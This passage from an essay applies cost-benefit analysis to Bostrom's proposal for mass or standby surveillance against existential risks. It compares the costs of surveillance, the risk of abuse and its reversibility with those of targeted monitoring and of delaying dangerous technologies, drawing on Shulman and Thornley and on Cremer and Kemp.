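The package passes the test even without counting benefits to future generations. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, its benefit is more than 20 times its cost.

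The 0.1 of a point is a judgment, so Cremer and Kemp could object to it as well. But the case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on it. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing their yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. Surveillance has no comparable support yet, though a trial could measure the savings from lower crime that Bostrom expects.

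Shulman and Thornley do not discuss mass surveillance, but their method can be applied to it. At Bostrom's $140 a person a year, monitoring 330 million Americans for a decade would cost about $460 billion. Suppose that other countries pay for their own systems. Suppose also that the benefits in the two cases come from preventing disasters on the scale that Shulman and Thornley consider, and that they arrive evenly over the century.

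| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk per decade | 0.015 points | 2.9 points |
| Value to Americans, on the cautious assumptions | About $97 billion | About $19 trillion |
| Cost of equipment and staff | About $460 billion | About $460 billion |
| Cost if wearing a tag also costs each person $1,000 a year in lost privacy | About $3.8 trillion | About $3.8 trillion |

In the low case, the costs of surveillance exceed its benefits even without counting the loss of privacy. In the high case, the benefits easily exceed the costs, even with an invented but substantial monetary value for privacy, although the table leaves out lock-in. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't rule out mass surveillance in principle, but it is incompatible with the argument that tiny reductions in risk can justify any burden.

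Shulman and Thornley also explain why the last measure on a list usually reduces risk the least. They imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads beyond 1,000 people and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first chance, which cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection then halves the second chance, but this cuts the total by only 0.25 points because less risk is left. If surveillance then halved the remaining risk, it would cut the total by 0.125 points, a quarter of the reduction it would have achieved alone.

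People who care about the distant future can also pay for protection that doesn't require surveillance. Shulman and Thornley suggest refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, they would raise $1.65 billion a year. Refuges would do little for the billions of people outside them, but they could give humanity a chance to recover from a catastrophe that would otherwise cause extinction.

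### Must the system exist before the danger does?

Bostrom thinks it could be fatal to wait until a dangerous technology appears before building a surveillance system, as someone who finds the low case more realistic might want to do. A reliable system would take many years to build, while a discovery that let anyone commit mass murder might give only hours or days of warning. There might be no usable warning if explaining the danger to the public would also teach people how to cause it.

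He supports this with the history of the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of their weapons would have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments have to persuade opponents at home, negotiate the details and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

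This history is better evidence about global governance than about surveillance. Disarmament requires governments to give up power, whereas surveillance gives them more. Cremer and Kemp note that Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. A frightened government would probably not take decades to approve cameras, though it would still need time to install them and make them reliable.

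The warning may also be longer than a few days. Bostrom says that some dangerous technologies would at first require expertise and special equipment, perhaps for several years, and that screening laboratory staff could reduce the danger during that time. If a worldwide surveillance system took ten years to build and the technology took six to become easy to use, waiting for the warning before building the system would leave the world exposed for four years. The exposure would last all ten years if the technology were easy to use from the start.

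### Standby surveillance

Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency. He acknowledges that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use it that way.

Standby also has technical problems. If the cameras record everything, the state already has a mass surveillance system, even if nobody looks at the recordings, and a later government could misuse the files. But if officers start recording only after a discovery, they can't check who has already bought the ingredients. A system that had hardly ever run would also have little data on innocent behaviour, so it would probably produce many false alarms in its first days, when mistakes would do the most harm.

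The cumulative risk of abuse would grow every year, even if the danger never arrived. If the chance that somebody permanently seized the system were one in 1,000 each year, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 per cent. If the resulting tyranny destroyed half the future's value, the expected loss would be almost 5 percentage points of that value, far more than the benefit in the low case.

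Mass surveillance might also outlast the threat that justified it. Cremer and Kemp argue that governments often keep emergency powers after an emergency ends, and that a threat to human survival would be an ideal excuse for new ones. They cite research finding that death tolls from natural disasters were higher where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters. This doesn't prove that the powers caused deaths, since governments may use more of them when a response is already going badly, but it gives no reason to think that they save lives.

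Governments sometimes give up surveillance powers. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, though only after Snowden revealed it. But governments would have to return a standby surveillance system to standby after every false alarm. If there were ten false alarms in a century, and governments had a 90 per cent chance of doing so after each one, the chance that they would do so all ten times would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent.

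### Four policies compared

| Policy | Protection against small actors | Reversibility | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted monitoring only | Good while weapons need something scarce; poor against a weapon made from common materials | High; governments can drop one control without losing the others | Lowest, though agencies may widen their lists of targets |
| Standby surveillance | Little until someone switches it on, then uncertain | Easy to switch off in theory, hard to dismantle | Considerable, and highest during a crisis |
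| Full surveillance | Potentially the widest, if it is accurate and covers every country | Low; it can identify the people who campaign against it | Highest |
| Delaying the technology | Strong while every capable country complies; fails once the discovery spreads | High for the ban, none for a discovery that has leaked | Usually low, but enforcement may mean watching researchers |

Targeted monitoring can become stronger without becoming universal. Bostrom suggests better systems for whistleblowers and wants research funders to ask whether a project would reduce the skill a bioterrorist needs.

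Delaying dangerous technologies lowers R directly, and could also lower t by allowing time to develop vaccines and other defences. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's approach leaves humanity with two bad options, which are to develop dangerous technologies under universal surveillance or to stop developing technology, which the approach counts as an existential catastrophe. They see no reason why governments could not ban only the dangerous technologies. They also doubt that slowing some technologies while speeding up others, as Bostrom recommends, would be easier than an outright ban.

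Cremer and Kemp give the example of weather modification. During the Vietnam War the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines, and they say that a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed further research. But the convention bans only hostile uses, and several countries still seed clouds to produce rain. States also gave up little, because changing the weather was never a very effective weapon. A technology that cured diseases or won wars would be much harder to stop.

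A pause would not expose humanity to much natural danger. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of 0 to 0.05 per cent for the risk of extinction from natural causes over a century. Even if a century's delay left humanity no better protected from asteroids and volcanoes, the added risk would be at most a third of the 0.15-point benefit of surveillance in the low case. The delay would do more harm by depriving people of medicines and other benefits.

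Governments can add surveillance later but may be unable to remove it, which is a reason to try targeted monitoring and selective delays first. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, postponing full surveillance for ten years would reduce the protection it provides by about 0.015 percentage points in the low case and 2.9 percentage points in the high case.
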